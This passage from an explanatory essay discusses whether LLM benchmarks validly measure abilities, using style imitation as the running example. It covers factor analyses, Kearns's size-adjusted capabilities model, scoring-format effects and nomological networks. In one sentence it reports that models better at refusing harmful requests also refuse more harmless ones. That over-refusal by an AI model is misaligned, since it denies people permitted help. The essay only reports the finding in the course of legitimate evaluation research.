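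The number of factors varies between studies too. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor behind ten benchmarks in 156 models, while an earlier study of 29 models found three. The *ADELE technical blog* cites conflicting results like these as a sign that the data don't meet the method's preconditions, including that the tests cover most of the relevant abilities. A factor for imitation cannot appear if none of the tests involve imitation.

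### Separating size from ability

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to separate a model's size from its abilities, and its abilities from its benchmark results. Ordinary factor models ignore size, so the main "ability" they find may be little more than a measure of how big each model is. A rival method, called observational scaling laws, extracts abilities with principal component analysis, which leaves no room for errors peculiar to one test. Kearns's structured capabilities model has two steps:

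abilities = w × log(size) + variation not due to size

score = L × abilities + error.

Here w measures how much each ability grows with size, and L measures how much each test depends on each ability. Kearns also adjusted the scores to allow for an S-shaped relationship with ability, because even a very poor model gets some multiple-choice questions right by guessing and no model can score above 100%.

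The data were the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 multiple-choice tasks from one of its benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard. To test predictions, Kearns left out one task at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted task to estimate how performance on it depended on those abilities, and predicted the top 20% from that relationship.

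| Method | Average squared error on the top 20% |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Observational scaling laws | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

Kearns concludes that the structured model predicts new tasks better than observational scaling laws do, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). The structured model had the lower error on 12 of the 19 tasks, and about 70% of the gap in average error came from a single task, on temporal sequences. The advantage over predicting from model size alone is much clearer, because both methods that estimated abilities did better on all 19 tasks.

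Kearns also argues that the dominant general factor in earlier studies was a proxy for size. In an ordinary factor model, one factor explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared. In the structured model, the two largest factors explained 41% and 36%. But a version with the S-shaped adjustment and no information about size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. The adjustment, rather than the inclusion of size, therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

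Model size explains part of the overlap between tasks. When Kearns subtracted its estimated effect from the scores, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The remaining correlation could come from a general ability, or from training data and developers' priorities. Hardy and colleagues, using the same leaderboard, consider the general factor real and stable, though they find that it rises strongly with size. The two studies therefore disagree more about whether a general factor is useful for describing what models can do than about the role of size.

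### What an imitation score should correlate with

Correlations can provide two kinds of evidence for construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to. Convergent evidence is a strong correlation with other measures of the same ability, and discriminant evidence is a weaker correlation with measures of different abilities. The table applies both to a test of style imitation. It shows the correlations expected across models after the tester has removed the effect of general ability.

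| Other measure | Expected correlation | What a different result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Blind ratings by expert readers | Strong | The score reflects something readers don't recognise as style |
| A different style classifier | Strong | The score depends on the habits of one classifier |
| Identifying the author of an unsigned passage | Moderate | Recognising and producing a style may be separate abilities |
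| Avoiding AI-text detection | Weak or moderate | The score mainly rewards losing the chatbot voice |
| Copying the author's phrases | Weak | The model may be recalling text |
| Maths and factual knowledge | Near zero | The score still contains general ability |

The table omits how well a model imitates other authors because this can't show whether the test is valid. A valid test could produce a strong correlation between Dickens and Austen scores, which would fit a general ability to imitate, or a weak one, which would fit separate skills. The tester could also score each model by its gain over a swapped target, which would remove some of the effect of general writing quality before any factor analysis.

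Scores on two tests may also correlate because the tests use the same scoring method. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed detecting this by measuring several abilities with several methods and comparing all the correlations. Suppose an AI judge and a panel of experts each rate models for style imitation and for clarity. If the judge's style ratings correlate at 0.8 with its clarity ratings but only at 0.3 with the experts' style ratings, the judge's style ratings reflect its general preferences more than the models' ability to imitate style.

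Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found this problem in existing benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the main analysis. A reasoning test and a knowledge test ranked models about as similarly as two reasoning tests did. In a subset covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, they estimated how much sharing a scoring format or a subject made two benchmarks rank models alike. When they distinguished three scoring formats, the effect was 0.28 for format and 0.14 for subject. When they separated only benchmarks scored by an AI judge from all the others, the effect was 0.53 for format and −0.06 for subject.

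This matters because imitation studies often rely on AI judges, as Gu and colleagues did, and some of the agreement between ratings could come from the judge.

An individual test can also measure the wrong thing. BBQ, one of the benchmarks that Desai and colleagues examined, is meant to detect social bias. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more with their results on reasoning tests than with their results on other tests of bias. A style test with long, complicated prompts could fail in the same way, because weak models would lose points for misreading the instructions.

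Some abilities did separate. Models that scored better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. But Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability before comparing benchmarks, so abilities that look the same in their results might differ without it.

Benchmark developers often don't report this kind of evidence. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these benchmarks, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, 35.2% made comparisons with benchmarks for similar abilities, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. "Writing like Dickens" would also need a definition, because sounding like Dickens to a scholar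 and matching his word frequencies are different achievements.

### Defining an ability by its relations to others

The table of expected correlations is a small example of what the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl called a nomological network in 1955. On their account, an ability gets its meaning from its relations to other abilities and to observable tasks, and researchers validate a test by checking those relations. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) argues that language-model research should adopt this account. Researchers would first set out the expected relations, then design tests for narrow tasks, check the correlations across many models, and revise the tests or the network where the results don't match the expected relations.

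For style imitation, the narrow tasks might include matching an author's sentence length, choosing suitable comparisons and keeping a consistent narrative voice. The network would link these to related abilities such as recognising an author's writing. If recognition and imitation were unrelated, the researchers would have to decide whether a test was bad or their idea of imitation was wrong. Freiesleben suggests doubting the benchmark first, because methods for designing benchmarks are still immature.

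The main rival is the psychologist Denny Borsboom's causal account, which holds that a test is valid only if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben replies that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have an ability such as reasoning as an internal attribute, and that research on models' internal workings has mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours. Refusing to talk about abilities until that changes would also rule out a useful way to describe and predict what models do.

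Samuel Messick and Michael Kane offer another alternative, which focuses on whether evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a score. Freiesleben considers this compatible with a network but thinks it gives too little guidance about what a complex ability is.

Borsboom objects to networks because correlations, however large, are not enough. Freiesleben answers that a causal structure, if it exists, should produce systematic correlations, so their absence counts against a test on either view. This is a good reason to check the correlations, and a network may be enough to justify calling an ability "style imitation". But it can't show whether the ability depends on one mechanism or many, because a general mechanism and a collection of separately trained skills could produce the same correlations. Testing that requires interventions on the model.

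### No imitation tests in the data

Researchers do not seem to have applied these methods to imitation yet. The six benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues used cover following instructions, maths, science, general knowledge and two kinds of reasoning. None of Kearns's 19 tasks tests imitation, and the closest to a test of style is probably sarcasm detection. The capability benchmarks in the study by Desai and colleagues cover knowledge, reasoning, comprehension and summarisation. None of the benchmarks with the largest weights in Epoch AI's two components tests imitation either.

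The existing imitation studies are too small to separate general from specific abilities. Wang and colleagues and Gupta and Ishihara each tested six models, and even the earlier factor analysis of 29 models did not meet the usual standards of fit. A suitable study could give the 53 models from Desai and colleagues at least two imitation tests for each of many authors, scored by both classifiers and expert readers. The same models would also take ordinary tests of maths, knowledge and writing. The study should include unpublished writers as well as famous ones, because shared training data could make scores for famous authors rise together.

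If scores for imitating famous and unpublished authors still rose together after the researchers controlled for general ability and writing quality, that would be evidence for a general ability to imitate. An extra correlation among the Dickens tests alone would suggest something specific to Dickens. This could be memorised text as easily as a skill, so the researchers would also have to check the output for copying.
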